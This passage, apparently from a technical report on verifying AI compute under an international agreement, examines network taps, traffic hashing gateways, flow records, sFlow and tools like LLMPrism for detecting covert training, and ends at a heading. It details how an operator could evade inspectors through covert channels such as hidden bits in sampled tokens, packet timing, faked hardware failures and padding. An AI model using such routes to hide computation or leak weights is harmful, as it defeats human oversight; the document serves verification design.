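These estimates rely on list prices and assumed discounts. For the border, Cankaya assumes a data center with 200,000 GPUs, multiplies the expected customer traffic by 100 as a safety margin, and estimates that it would need about 300 transceivers and 150 processors. These would cost $885,000, or just under 0.01% of a $9.3 billion facility. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be under 0.1%.

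The discrepancy between the two storage figures looks like a slip. For a pod of 256 GPUs worth about $12 million, the appendix lists $20,000 to $30,000 for receivers and $15,000 to $30,000 for processors. The total is $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the pod's value, which matches the main text. If the storage network has no single-mode links to tap, replacing transceivers adds about $40,000 and brings the total to 0.6% to 0.8%. The appendix gives 0.6% to 0.75% as the cost before that replacement, but this range fits the itemized costs much better if it already includes the new transceivers.

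Replacement also explains much of the range in cost for the compute network. A pod whose outgoing links already use single-mode fiber would need about $25,000 of equipment, or 0.2%. Refitting a network that doesn't use it would cost around 1% of the facility's cost, compared with 0.1% if the operator ordered suitable transceivers from the start. An agreement could therefore save money by setting standards for new data centers before inspections begin.

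Supply may limit taps more than price does. Cankaya's design for the compute network uses an optical switch in each pod to connect one link at a time to the processors. He puts the world's stock at 15 million H100-equivalent GPUs (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022), which would need about 58,600 switches. The 100 million projected for 2027 would need about 390,600. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 optical switches in 2023, and he cites a forecast of a little over 50,000 for 2029. He would install taps at the border first, add the storage network within about a year, and spend several years on the compute network.

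Tests of actual hardware could change all of these figures. Cankaya reports that Amodo, a British hardware engineering company, is studying whether splitters work at the speeds of current links, and describes its comparison of tap technologies for light loss, reliability and delay. Amodo Design's job advertisement, *AI Verification*, mentions proofs of concept and full system prototypes but gives no test results. Amodo has also built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of server trays, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin report, but a limiter doesn't record traffic for inspectors.

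*Fides*, an open-source testbed, implements a packet-hashing tap in software. Such software can test how a tap handles packets, but not whether enough light reaches the monitor. *Fides* reports that Amodo graded 17 strands of engineering work needed for verification with taps and found only four active. Cankaya says that the most advanced active warden he knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and that nobody has yet built a warden in fixed hardware logic, which would be harder to subvert.

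### How each side checks the other's device

If the inspectors control a tap, the operator has to let a rival's electronics read model weights, customers' messages and other secrets. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps a critical point of failure for both parties and proposes tapping the taps themselves, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

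The operator can check what the inspectors' device sends out because the device sends only hashes. The operator puts a passive splitter on the device's outgoing fiber and receives a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Since the operator also has the original traffic, it can compute the same hashes and compare them. A mismatch means that the device is faulty or is sending something it shouldn't. Both parties have to trust the splitter, but it contains no electronics, and either side can examine the fused glass under a microscope or take a sample to a laboratory.

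Even when the hashes are correct, the inspectors' device could leak secrets in how it sends them, such as through tiny variations in timing or light. To remove these variations, the operator can receive the signal with its own equipment, convert it to electrical form, and resend it in batches. A second splitter then returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspectors' device, which compares it with what it sent to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes. Cankaya would also leave timestamps out of the device's output, because nobody could check their last digits. Each party would record the arrival times itself.

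A malicious device could still leak information by producing a wrong hash on purpose, since the resulting fault would convey one bit. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

Active taps need another check because they can edit the traffic. The operator can put a splitter on each side of the tap and compare what goes in with what comes out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same principle to the border, where processors belonging to parties that distrust each other check one another's results. Cankaya notes that this kind of design still needs testing by people trying to break it, and that it isn't clear how to raise an alarm securely when the results differ.

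These arrangements protect the operator's secrets and let the inspectors confirm that the operator hasn't altered the device's output. They don't help the inspectors if the operator alters the device's input, so the link between the splitter and the inspectors' receiver must be guarded in the same way as the data center's other cables.

### What encryption hides

Encryption scrambles the contents of a packet, so an inspector cannot tell whether it holds a gradient, a piece of a key-value cache or dummy bytes. A tap can still record how much data passed along a cable, when, and in which direction. An all-reduce that sends the same large amount of data both ways every 10 seconds would look much the same with or without encryption. The addresses in the packet's header often stay readable too, although encrypting the whole link can hide them.

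Encryption helps an operator who adds padding, though. Encrypted dummy bytes look the same as encrypted gradients, so inspectors who can't decrypt the traffic can measure the total but not how much of it is real.

Inspectors can decrypt the recording later only if they can get the keys. With ordinary encryption, the company running the servers holds the keys, and it can save them and hand them over for an audit after the session ends. Confidential computing, which Nvidia is extending to more of its hardware, creates the keys inside protected parts of the chips and hides them from the company. If the chips discard those keys, nobody can decrypt the recording. Inspectors would then need the operator to leave the tapped links unencrypted, or they would have to install active taps that decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic.

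For now, encryption affects relatively few links. As of April 2026, Cankaya reported that Google's TPUs, Amazon's AI chips and AMD's accelerators didn't encrypt the connections between chips, and that most frontier AI work ran on unencrypted internal networks. He expected efficient encryption of Nvidia's compute network to arrive with its Rubin generation at the earliest. An agreement that relies on reading packet contents should settle who keeps the keys before that hardware becomes common.

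### Paths around the tap

A tap on every fiber still misses data that leaves by another route. Researchers have used other methods to send data much faster than the radio signal of about 1,000 bits a second mentioned earlier. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ordinary memory chips sent 300,000 bits a second at point-blank range and 100,000 through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Purpose-built devices can be much faster still. One laboratory used ultrasound to send 17 million bits a second through 6 centimeters of steel, and household products already send several million over power lines.

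Even the ultrasonic link would need a week to send the gradient from the DeepSeek-R1 example once, so these channels matter mainly for sending commands to a covert job, or getting its results out, past the tapped border. If the job runs inside one rack or pod, where the taps may miss its gradients, these small messages might be the only traffic the inspectors could catch.

MIRI proposes to limit hidden channels to a few thousand bits a second instead of eliminating them. At 5,000 bits a second, an operator could move about 54 megabytes a day. That is plenty for commands and text, but copying a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take over three years. The limit rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest possible data rate C of a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and noise power N:

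C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

To limit a one-gigahertz-wide radio channel to 1,000 bits a second, inspectors must keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. They can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters on the power lines, and raise the noise with jammers. Because the inspectors generate the jamming themselves, they can subtract it from their sensors' readings and look for a transmitter's signal in what remains.

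A tapped fiber can also carry a hidden signal, for example at a wavelength that the inspectors' receiver doesn't detect. Inspectors can stop this at the edge of a pod by converting all the light to electrical signals and retransmitting the data with their own lasers. This requires a handful of transceivers for a self-contained serving pod, but hundreds for a pod that takes part in large-scale pretraining.

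Inspectors can search the servers for hidden hardware by checking a random sample. If a fraction p of the devices contains hidden hardware and a check always finds it, the probability of finding at least one case in n random checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Checking 300 devices gives a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects 1% of them. Dismantling ten racks gives less than a 10% chance, and at about $4 million a rack it could destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment. MIRI puts the parts for the other defenses at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. That estimate excludes the cost of taps, guards and inspections.

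## Reading traffic at the border of the data center

Border routers, like the switches inside the building, keep a byte counter for each interface, the socket where a link plugs in. *The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000) set the standard for these counters. According to Observium's reference page *ifHCOutOctets*, the outgoing counter gives the total number of bytes sent, including the framing around each packet. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after 4.3 gigabytes, which takes a third of a second on a 100-gigabit link, while a 64-bit counter would take about 47 years. The count can also jump when the router's management system restarts, so inspectors need the timestamp the router keeps for such breaks.

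Inspectors subtract one reading from the next to calculate the average rate between them. They can't tell from this rate whether the bytes were answers to customers or a copy of a model.

### What flow records contain

NetFlow, a format from the router maker Cisco, and IPFIX, the internet standard based on it, break the traffic total down into flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass a point in the network during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally these are the source and destination addresses, the port numbers that identify the programs at each end, and the transport protocol. A request and its reply are separate flows because they travel in opposite directions.

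A record can hold the flow's byte and packet counts, its addresses and port numbers, and the times of its first and last packets (Claise, 2004, *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9*). The router sends the record when the flow ends or goes silent, at regular intervals if it runs long, or early if the router is short of memory.

Suppose a model streams a 500-token answer, sending one 250-byte packet per token every 30 milliseconds. A typical flow record would show 500 packets and 125 kilobytes, plus headers, over 15 seconds. It wouldn't show the words or the gaps between packets, so 500 packets of random bytes with the same size and total duration would give the same record. IPFIX can also carry packet contents, but flow records usually leave them out.

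Inspectors may learn less from the addresses than they would hope. Cankaya notes that a customer's encrypted connection typically ends at the company's edge servers, which are elsewhere, and that traffic reaching the data center is therefore often readable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes instead that the company also encrypts traffic between the edge servers and the data center. In both cases, the address at the other end of most flows would belong to the company, and one long-lived connection could carry requests from thousands of customers.

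Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, it has about a 61% chance of missing the 500-packet answer entirely. The estimated daily total would still be accurate, because a pod sending 385,000 packets a second would produce about 33 million samples a day, with a random error of roughly 0.02%. Inspectors can therefore use sampled records to estimate volume but not to follow individual conversations.

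Claise warns that people may have a strong incentive to forge flow records, and NetFlow version 9 has no built-in protection against forgery. IPFIX adds encryption and requires the router and the collector to authenticate each other. This stops an outsider from altering records in transit, but to guard against forgery by the operator, inspectors would have to compile the same records from their own tap.

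### How much traffic honest serving should send

To judge a reading, inspectors need to know what a pod of 256 GPUs would send if it were serving at full capacity. Cankaya applies DeepSeek's throughput to the pod's 26 decoding servers, which gives about 385,000 tokens a second. A token is only about four characters of text, but OpenAI's streaming format wraps each one in labels such as the model's name and the time. His example message has 228 characters, which he rounds up to 250 bytes:

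385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second.

Prompts need far less wrapping because each arrives as one block. The pod's six prefill servers take in about 1.8 megabytes a second, so over 50 times as much data leaves the pod as enters it. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 781 such pods and would send roughly 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya calls this a minimum for machines fully busy with serving, because other, less important traffic could be larger.

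The *Fingerprinting* paper reaches a similar figure. It assumes 2,000 tokens a second per GPU and 200 bytes per token, which gives 320 gigabits a second for 100,000 GPUs, or 640 for 200,000. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates rely on DeepSeek's throughput and OpenAI's format.

The result depends heavily on how many tokens each message carries. If each message carried ten tokens, the wrapping would add a tenth as many bytes per token, and the pod would send about 0.09 gigabits a second. If customers received each 500-token answer in one piece, the pod would send about 0.014 gigabits a second.

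In an experiment Cankaya reports, a fast, lightweight image generator on H100 GPUs produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model. He seems to mean 300 times the bare text, before compression, which would be about 3.7 gigabits a second for the pod. Video takes more computation for each second of footage. If we assume, for illustration, that a GPU needs a minute to make a five-second clip, and that the clip takes up 10 megabits per second of footage, the pod would send about 0.21 gigabits a second.

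| Output | Pod of 256 GPUs, Gb/s | Site of 200,000 GPUs, Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Text, one token per message | 0.77 | 600 |
| Text, ten tokens per message | 0.09 | 69 |
| Text, 500-token answers sent whole | 0.014 | 11 |
| Images, uncompressed | 3.7 | 2,900 |
| Images, compressed tenfold | 0.37 | 290 |
| Video, illustrative | 0.21 | 170 |

Legitimate text traffic can vary by a factor of 55 while the GPUs do the same work. It can fall further when demand is low, or when a model writes long reasoning that the customer never receives. Inspectors therefore can't use one threshold for every site. They need the operator to declare the output format and the number of tokens served. They can then multiply the tokens by the format's bytes per token and check whether the result matches the bytes at the border.

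Even if the traffic perfectly matched what inspectors expected, they could not tell from it how many GPUs did the work. A small model might generate ten times as many tokens per GPU as the one in the example. About 26 GPUs could then produce all the traffic expected from 256, and inspectors could not learn from the border readings what the other 230 were doing.

### Why a busy border cannot rule out training

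Training sends little traffic across the border, because none of the 134 gigabytes of gradients a second in the DeepSeek-R1 example has to leave the building. Training data has to come in, and the operator will eventually want to send the finished model out, but both are small by comparison.

Suppose a covert training run on 2,048 GPUs uses 15 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each, or 60 terabytes. The same GPUs would send that much data in about 22 hours of serving with one token per message. They would send 1.34 terabytes, the size of the finished model, in half an hour. The operator could also have stored the dataset in the building before inspections began.

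Heavy border traffic in the declared format therefore supports a claim that the site serves a model, provided the users are real. Very little traffic is good evidence against a claim that thousands of GPUs are answering outside customers. But neither observation can rule out training, because a site can serve customers with some of its GPUs and train on the rest.

When training is spread over several sites, gradients have to cross the border, which includes links to the company's other data centers. If two sites each held one copy of the model and synchronized at every step, each would send about 1,070 gigabits a second to the other. That is more than the 600 gigabits a second expected from a site of 200,000 GPUs that only served text. Synchronizing once every 100 steps, as in DiLoCo, would cut the average to about 11 gigabits a second, under 2% of the serving traffic.

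Inspectors could easily miss the smaller flow in a traffic total, but it would stand out more in flow records. These would show equal amounts of data moving in both directions between two of the operator's own sites, week after week, whereas streamed text and copies of models or backups travel mostly one way. A company may have honest reasons for heavy two-way traffic between its sites, so inspectors would treat this pattern as a reason to ask questions, not as proof.

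### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the border

Inspectors can get much stronger evidence from the same links if they can later check what the traffic contained. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four colleagues propose a gateway device that hashes all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Once the inspectors have a hash, the operator can't pass off other data as the original, since finding different data with the same hash is infeasible.

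The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator's front-end server removes the encryption from incoming traffic before passing it to the gateway. If the operator also encrypts links inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator saves the keys.
2. The gateway, which is an active tap, overwrites free fields in the packet headers.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
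4. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the inspectors over a separate fiber. Both parties record when the hash arrives.
5. The operator stores the original data, with an index that links each hash to the requests and answers behind it.
6. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes, and the operator has to deliver the matching data to a separate facility. The facility reruns the declared work and checks whether it produces the same hashes.

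The second step matters because even a port number can carry a message. A sender who chooses between two port numbers sends one bit per connection, and at 1,000 connections a second that is about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway can't use a fixed rule for the new values, because an attacker who can predict some of these fields can hijack connections. It also can't let either party choose them, since that party could then hide messages in them.

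So the parties generate random numbers jointly. Each party's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differ. The result is random if at least one of the two numbers is. The devices prepare these values in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them.

The gateway is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret computation out of the building unnoticed. It doesn't stop the computation itself. An operator who trained a model in secret couldn't use it to answer customers, because its answers wouldn't match a rerun of the declared model. But the operator could leave the weights on a drive in the building and wait for the agreement to end, so inspectors would also have to control what happens to the drives.

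### Checking the declared work later

The *Fingerprinting* paper gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and the next with 70. The first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the second hash begins with the remaining 40. If the inspectors challenge the first hash, the operator looks it up in the index and sends both prompts, with their answers, to the facility. The facility has to rebuild the exact contents of those 150 packets, in order.

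On a busy site, 150 consecutive packets could belong to 150 different answers, so if each answer had 500 tokens, one challenge could require rerunning up to 75,000 tokens. At the speed of the pod in the serving estimate, 3,200 challenges would still take only about 44 GPU-hours. If chosen at random, those challenges would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who had misreported 0.1% of the records. The chance would drop to 0.3% if only one record in a million were false.

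Hashing packets in larger groups takes less storage, but checking each hash takes more recomputation. With one hash per packet, the hashes from 100,000 GPUs would fill 200 petabytes a year. Inspectors would store almost nothing with one hash per month, but checking it would mean rerunning a month of work. Groups of 150 packets would reduce the 200 petabytes to about 1.3. The operator would also have to store the original data, about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This estimate covers only the drives, but it assumes the worst case, with a full set of labels for every token and no compression.

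Small groups would also expose customers' messages, because an inspector who knew the format could hash every likely answer and look for matches. By the paper's calculation, which uses the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip as an upper limit, an inspector could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. That would be enough to uncover any sequence of fewer than four tokens, or about seven if only 1,000 words are plausible at each position. The paper recommends at least ten tokens per message, or about 100 packets per hash. That message length would also cut the expected border traffic almost ninefold, so inspectors would have to adjust their baseline.

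For the checking facility, Cankaya proposes a room of computers that has no outside connection and releases only what both parties have agreed to disclose. The operator would label each stretch of hashes with the files or answers it supposedly covers. Inspectors don't need to trust these labels, because a false one will fail when they challenge it. Since honest work can also fail a rerun, the parties need to agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more and more until they can tell whether an error or cheating caused the mismatch.

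The design must cover every outside link. It also depends on the operator keeping the data for as long as the agreement requires, and on rules that limit diagnostics nobody can recompute, such as exact chip temperatures, because an operator could hide messages in them.

No one has tested the complete system yet. A software simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 320 gigabits a second expected from 100,000 GPUs. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than getting all the parts to work together against a determined operator.

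### What could still leak out

Any freedom that remains in the outgoing traffic could carry a hidden message. The *Fingerprinting* paper estimates the capacity of three such channels.

The largest is the model's own answers. A model usually picks each token partly at random, but the operator can record the random numbers so that a rerun makes the same choices. Small rounding differences between machines can still change a token, so the checker has to accept some mismatches. The paper estimates that this tolerance leaves about 0.1 bits per token for a hidden message. For 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

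200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The channel would be much less useful for linking a covert training run across sites, since sending the 1.34-terabyte gradient once would take about three days. Covert serving would also be limited to at most about 0.6% of the declared output, because each hidden token needs 16 to 32 bits, which take 160 to 320 honest tokens to carry.

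Packet timing and order form another channel. If packets are released every 10 milliseconds on a 100-gigabit link, the operator could choose to send any number up to 625,000 each time. That choice conveys about 19 bits, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The gateway can close most of this channel by fixing the order and the number of packets per connection. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

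An operator could also leak data by faking hardware failures. Judging by Meta's records from training Llama 3, hardware fails about once per 50,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 96 failures a day for 200,000 GPUs. If the operator used each failure to cut off an answer at a chosen point among 8,000 tokens, each would convey about 13 bits. The total would be around 1,000 bits a day, which is enough for a short message but far too little to move a model.

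The figure of 40 million bits a second assumes that every GPU is serving at full speed and that the operator controls every answer. In April, Cankaya guessed that a tightly controlled border would leak only about 100 bits a second, and called the leak rate the most important unknown in judging whether border taps are enough on their own. Most of the 400,000-fold difference between the two figures probably depends on how exactly a facility can repeat a model's calculations. Exact repetition is already possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek has published software that removes the dependence on grouping, supposedly with little loss of speed. If inspectors could require such software and a full log of settings, they could reject any answer that differed from the repeated calculation by even one token.

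The gateway puts no comparable limit on incoming messages. Customers can write anything in a prompt, so instructions for a covert job could arrive in ordinary-looking requests.

### What a forgery would have to reproduce

Inspectors with only flow records can check the traffic's endpoints, timing and volume, but not its contents. If they also have hashes and can demand the original data, they can rerun the computation, and forged traffic has to match the results.

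| Feature | With flow records only | With hashes and later challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Bytes and packets in each direction that fit the declared tokens and format | The same, with original data for every byte |
| Timing | Flows that start, last and end like real demand | The same, at a pace the declared machines could sustain |
| Addresses | Plausible destinations, which may be the company's own edge servers | The same |
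| Requests | No readable content | Complete prompts and files that match the hashes from the day they arrived |
| Answers | Filler of the right size | Text or images that the declared model produces again in a rerun |
| Computing | Enough to generate the filler | Enough to run the declared model on nearly every request, because the operator can't predict which ones inspectors will choose |
| Records | Consistent totals | An index from each hash to its requests, model version and settings |

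The computing requirement is the biggest change, because GPUs producing genuine answers aren't available for training. The *Fingerprinting* paper argues that after enough successful checks, inspectors can be confident that the operator had no time left for hidden work. This holds only if the declared work keeps the machines busy. If a pod's answers account for 60% of its capacity, inspectors could rerun every answer successfully and still not know how the pod spent 73,728 GPU-hours a month. Inspectors would have to measure inside the building to find out what the GPUs did in that time.

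## Reading leaf and spine switches

The leaf and spine switches are the first place inside the building where inspectors can measure traffic between servers. They can use four instruments. Port counters give totals, sFlow adds the headers of a few random packets, mirroring copies every packet, and in-band network telemetry records how long packets waited and how full the queues were. More detailed measurements produce more data, and all four instruments normally depend on switches that the operator controls.

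### Port counters at one minute and at one microsecond

Leaf and spine switches keep the same kind of port counters as border routers. The pod of 256 GPUs described earlier has 512 leaf ports, half facing the servers and half facing the spines, and reading four 8-byte counters from each port produces only 16 kilobytes. But as at the border, inspectors learn only the total since the last reading.

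How much the counter reveals therefore depends on how often inspectors read it. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, 72 GPUs hold one copy of the model and send 1.34 terabytes of gradients every 10 seconds. Each GPU's share is 18.6 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit port can send in 0.37 seconds. Inspectors who read the counter every second would see one or two large readings followed by eight or nine small ones, six times a minute. Inspectors who read it once a minute would see a steady average of 1.9 gigabytes a second, which a server could also produce by transferring cached prompts all day.

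Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, had this problem even though no one was trying to mislead them. SAKURAONE is a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs, with 16 leaf switches in two pods and eight spine switches. A single project was using it to develop medical language models. They tried to measure the traffic of two jobs, one on 64 servers and one on 32. Byte counters at the NICs, read about once a minute, showed peaks of 22.6 and 18.9 gigabytes a second per port. The true peaks may have been higher, because a one-minute average smooths out bursts shorter than a second.

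The switch counters gave totals for a whole pod, which Konishi and colleagues couldn't attribute to individual jobs. The first job used both pods, but the researchers had counters from only one. The second job shared its pod with another job on six servers.

The second job's readings are also odd. Over a few seconds, the leaf ports facing the servers carried 254.5 to 626.9 gigabytes a second, while the ports facing the spines carried 615.5 to 1,231.7. In a two-tier network, every byte that passes between a leaf and a spine should also pass between that leaf and a server, so the second total shouldn't exceed the first. Konishi and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from how or when the system read the counters. Inspectors would want to compare these totals on any cluster, but they should expect some honest operators to fail the check until someone has cleaned up the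 data.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's Ethernet system for AI clusters, whose switches and NICs can stream much faster readings, at intervals of 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. The switches also keep histograms of bandwidth at a resolution of one microsecond. At that resolution, an exchange such as an all-reduce shows up as separate messages of a few megabytes. Each message takes on the order of ten microseconds to send and depends on earlier ones. If one server is slow, all the others wait for it at every message. Their ports then either send at full speed or sit idle, so the histogram has two peaks with little between them.

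Nvidia's engineers use these readings to find faults. In one case, they traced sharp dips in bandwidth during an exchange to a background process that periodically took up a server's resources. In another, ports that never quite reached full speed led them to a wrong software setting. Inspectors with the same readings could probably detect fairly small disturbances in a job's traffic, although the engineers had the advantage of knowing what was running.

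A histogram with two peaks doesn't prove training, because honest decoding with expert parallelism also sends data in bursts. During decoding, the servers exchange results at every layer, and a model with 61 layers that takes 50 milliseconds per token spends about 0.8 milliseconds on each. Inspectors would need a time series to check whether the slower rhythm of training steps lies on top of these fast bursts, because a histogram doesn't preserve the order of events.

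### What sFlow's random samples can measure

Port counters don't show which servers are communicating, but sFlow can, by copying the beginning of a few packets. *sFlow Version 5* (Phaal and Lavine, 2004) specifies a simple way to choose them. The switch picks a random number, subtracts one for each packet that passes, copies a packet when the number reaches zero, and then picks a new number. Every packet must have the same chance of being copied, whichever conversation it belongs to.

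Each sample includes the packet's full length, the ports where it entered and left the switch, the sampling rate, and a running count of all packets the switch could have sampled. The switch also sends its ordinary port counters at regular intervals. The sFlow.org page *Specifications* lists extensions that report packets the switch dropped and add the delay and queue depth for sampled packets.

By default, the switches described in Nokia's documentation copy 256 bytes of each sampled packet. The headers take up less than 100 of those bytes, so each sample would also include over 150 bytes of content. On an unencrypted network, that content could be about 75 numbers from a gradient or part of a customer's cached prompt. Operators will probably insist that the switches cut samples off after the headers.

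How much inspectors can learn depends on the number of samples. Suppose a 400-gigabit port is completely full of 4,096-byte packets and the switch samples one packet in 32,768:

400 billion bits ÷ 8 ÷ 4,096 bytes ≈ 12.2 million packets a second

12.2 million ÷ 32,768 ≈ 373 samples a second, or about 22,350 a minute.

If the samples are random, a count of n samples has a relative standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.67% for 22,350 samples. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so inspectors would know the minute's volume to within about 1.3%.

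The port counter already gives that volume exactly, so the samples are more useful for dividing it up by destination. If 1% of the packets went to one server, inspectors would have about 224 samples of them a minute, and the margin of error would be 13%. Over a day, that margin would shrink to about 0.35%. Inspectors can therefore use sFlow to build an accurate daily table of how much each server sent to every other server.

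Sampling is nearly useless for short events. A 10-millisecond burst at full speed would produce about four samples, with a 2% chance of producing none. A one-millisecond burst would produce none about 69% of the time. The samples also lack individual timestamps. The switch sends them in batches, each with a clock reading in milliseconds taken near the time of sending, so inspectors know only roughly when each packet passed.

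Still, sFlow can catch a large gradient exchange, and an operator couldn't count on random sampling to miss it. Sending 1.34 terabytes takes about 327 million packets, which would produce around 10,000 samples across the 72 ports, or 139 per port, within 0.37 seconds. If the copies exchanged gradients only once every 100 steps, inspectors would still get around 10,000 samples every 17 minutes.

A full port would produce about 95 kilobytes of samples a second at Nokia's default size, a negligible load. But gaps in the samples can have innocent causes. When a switch produces too many samples, it may halve its sampling rate, and Phaal and Lavine specify that it must not return to the old setting by itself. One busy minute could therefore leave inspectors with half as many samples for months. They can correct for this because each sample includes the current rate. Lost samples are harder to account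 for. The switch reports how many it has dropped, but a switch that can't detect losses always reports zero, so a zero doesn't show that every sample was kept. Sequence numbers help inspectors find some of the gaps.

### Copying every packet

Mirroring gives inspectors every packet instead of one in thousands. One form of it, Encapsulated Remote Switch Port Analyzer (ERSPAN), sends the copies over the network to a separate server, so inspectors don't need a recorder beside every switch. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on a large training platform, where the switches copy only the relevant parts of packets. Software then combines the copies into flow records like those at the border, but with a list of the switches each flow passed through.

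If each copy were only 128 bytes long, including its new wrapping, a full 400-gigabit port would produce 1.6 gigabytes of copies a second. That is about 3% of the original traffic, but still over 16,000 times as much data as sFlow produces. Inspectors would have to quickly turn the copies into flow records and then discard the copies.

Because mirroring copies every packet, inspectors can time each one as precisely as the equipment allows and add up the exact size of each transfer. They lose any part of a packet that the switch cuts off, and an overloaded mirror port is most likely to drop copies during the bursts that inspectors care about. Some switches also restrict which instruments inspectors can combine. For example, Nokia's documentation describes switches that reject a configuration that both mirrors a port's outgoing packets and samples them with sFlow.

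### Finding jobs in the flow records

LLMPrism is the best evidence so far of how much inspectors could learn from flow records. Jiang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built the system to diagnose slow training jobs for customers who keep their configurations private. Huawei Cloud has run it on its platform since October 2024. It doesn't read packet contents or put software on customers' machines.

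LLMPrism starts by sorting GPUs into jobs. If GPU A exchanges traffic with B, and B with C, all three go into one group. A single job can produce several such groups, because GPUs within a server may communicate only over internal links that never reach a switch. For example, if a job runs on 32 servers with eight GPUs each, and each GPU exchanges network traffic only with the GPUs in the same position on other servers, the job produces eight separate groups. LLMPrism then looks up which servers each group uses and merges groups that use exactly the same servers.

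Jiang and colleagues tried this on one minute of flow records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 jobs, and the internal customers who owned them helped confirm the result by hand. The reported 100% accuracy for job recognition therefore comes from a single cluster.

Next, LLMPrism classifies each pair of GPUs by the traffic between them. Pipeline-parallel pairs send blocks of the same size many times per step. Data-parallel pairs exchange gradients, which are much larger and split into flows of several sizes. For each pair, LLMPrism counts the distinct flow sizes in each step and takes the most common count across steps. If that count is one, it labels the pair as pipeline parallel. Otherwise, it labels the pair as data parallel.

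To do this, it first has to find where each step begins and ends. Flows within a step follow one another closely, with a longer gap before the next step. LLMPrism looks for sudden changes in these gaps with a method called Bayesian online changepoint detection, which tracks the number of observations r since the last change:

r at time t = 0 if a change occurs at t, and otherwise r at time t − 1, plus 1.

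The method calculates how likely it is that r has just dropped to zero, and LLMPrism marks a boundary when the probability exceeds 95%.

Some data-parallel pairs look like pipeline pairs at first, perhaps because the record is incomplete. LLMPrism corrects their labels by inferring that if A and B share gradients, and B and C do too, then A and C belong to the same data-parallel group. Jiang and colleagues tested the labels on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, whose true configuration they knew. Without the correction, LLMPrism labeled 96% of pairs correctly from one minute of records and 99.61% from ten minutes. With the correction, it labeled every pair correctly even from one minute.

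Finally, LLMPrism reconstructs a timeline for each GPU, taking the end of a burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a step. The team compared this timeline with logs and software measurements from a training job on 1,024 GPUs and found an error of at most 0.3%, which would be 30 milliseconds for a 10-second step.

These results are impressive for a system that uses only addresses, sizes and times. But nobody in these tests was hiding anything, and LLMPrism didn't have to distinguish training from serving. It assumes that the jobs are training and has no label for anything else.

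LLMPrism could easily misclassify honest serving. The size of a cache transfer depends on the length of the prompt. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, a 1,000-token prompt produces 70 megabytes and a 3,000-token prompt produces 210. A pair of GPUs exchanging these transfers would have many flow sizes, so LLMPrism might well give it the same label as a pair that exchanges gradients. Expert traffic would also be a problem, because LLMPrism sorts pairs into only two types and expert parallelism isn't one of them.

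The grouping rule is also fragile outside a training platform. If many independent copies of a model shared a cache, their traffic with the cache would put them all in the same group. Even a few stray packets between two jobs would put both jobs in one group. Inspectors could require a minimum volume of traffic before treating two GPUs as connected, but they would need tests on serving clusters to find a suitable minimum.

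Training steps may be harder to find in some jobs than in others. Konishi and colleagues profiled one GPU during a GPT-3 training benchmark on 32 servers and found that 72.3% of its communication time overlapped with computing. Pipeline transfers took 91.2% of that communication time and the gradient all-reduce only 3.8%. These are shares of time, not bytes, and the job used an unusually deep pipeline of 16 stages. In such a job, inspectors might have to pick out a short gradient burst from frequent pipeline traffic. The jobs used to test LLMPrism included software that overlaps communication with computing, so overlap alone does not necessarily defeat the method.

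### Telemetry inside the packets

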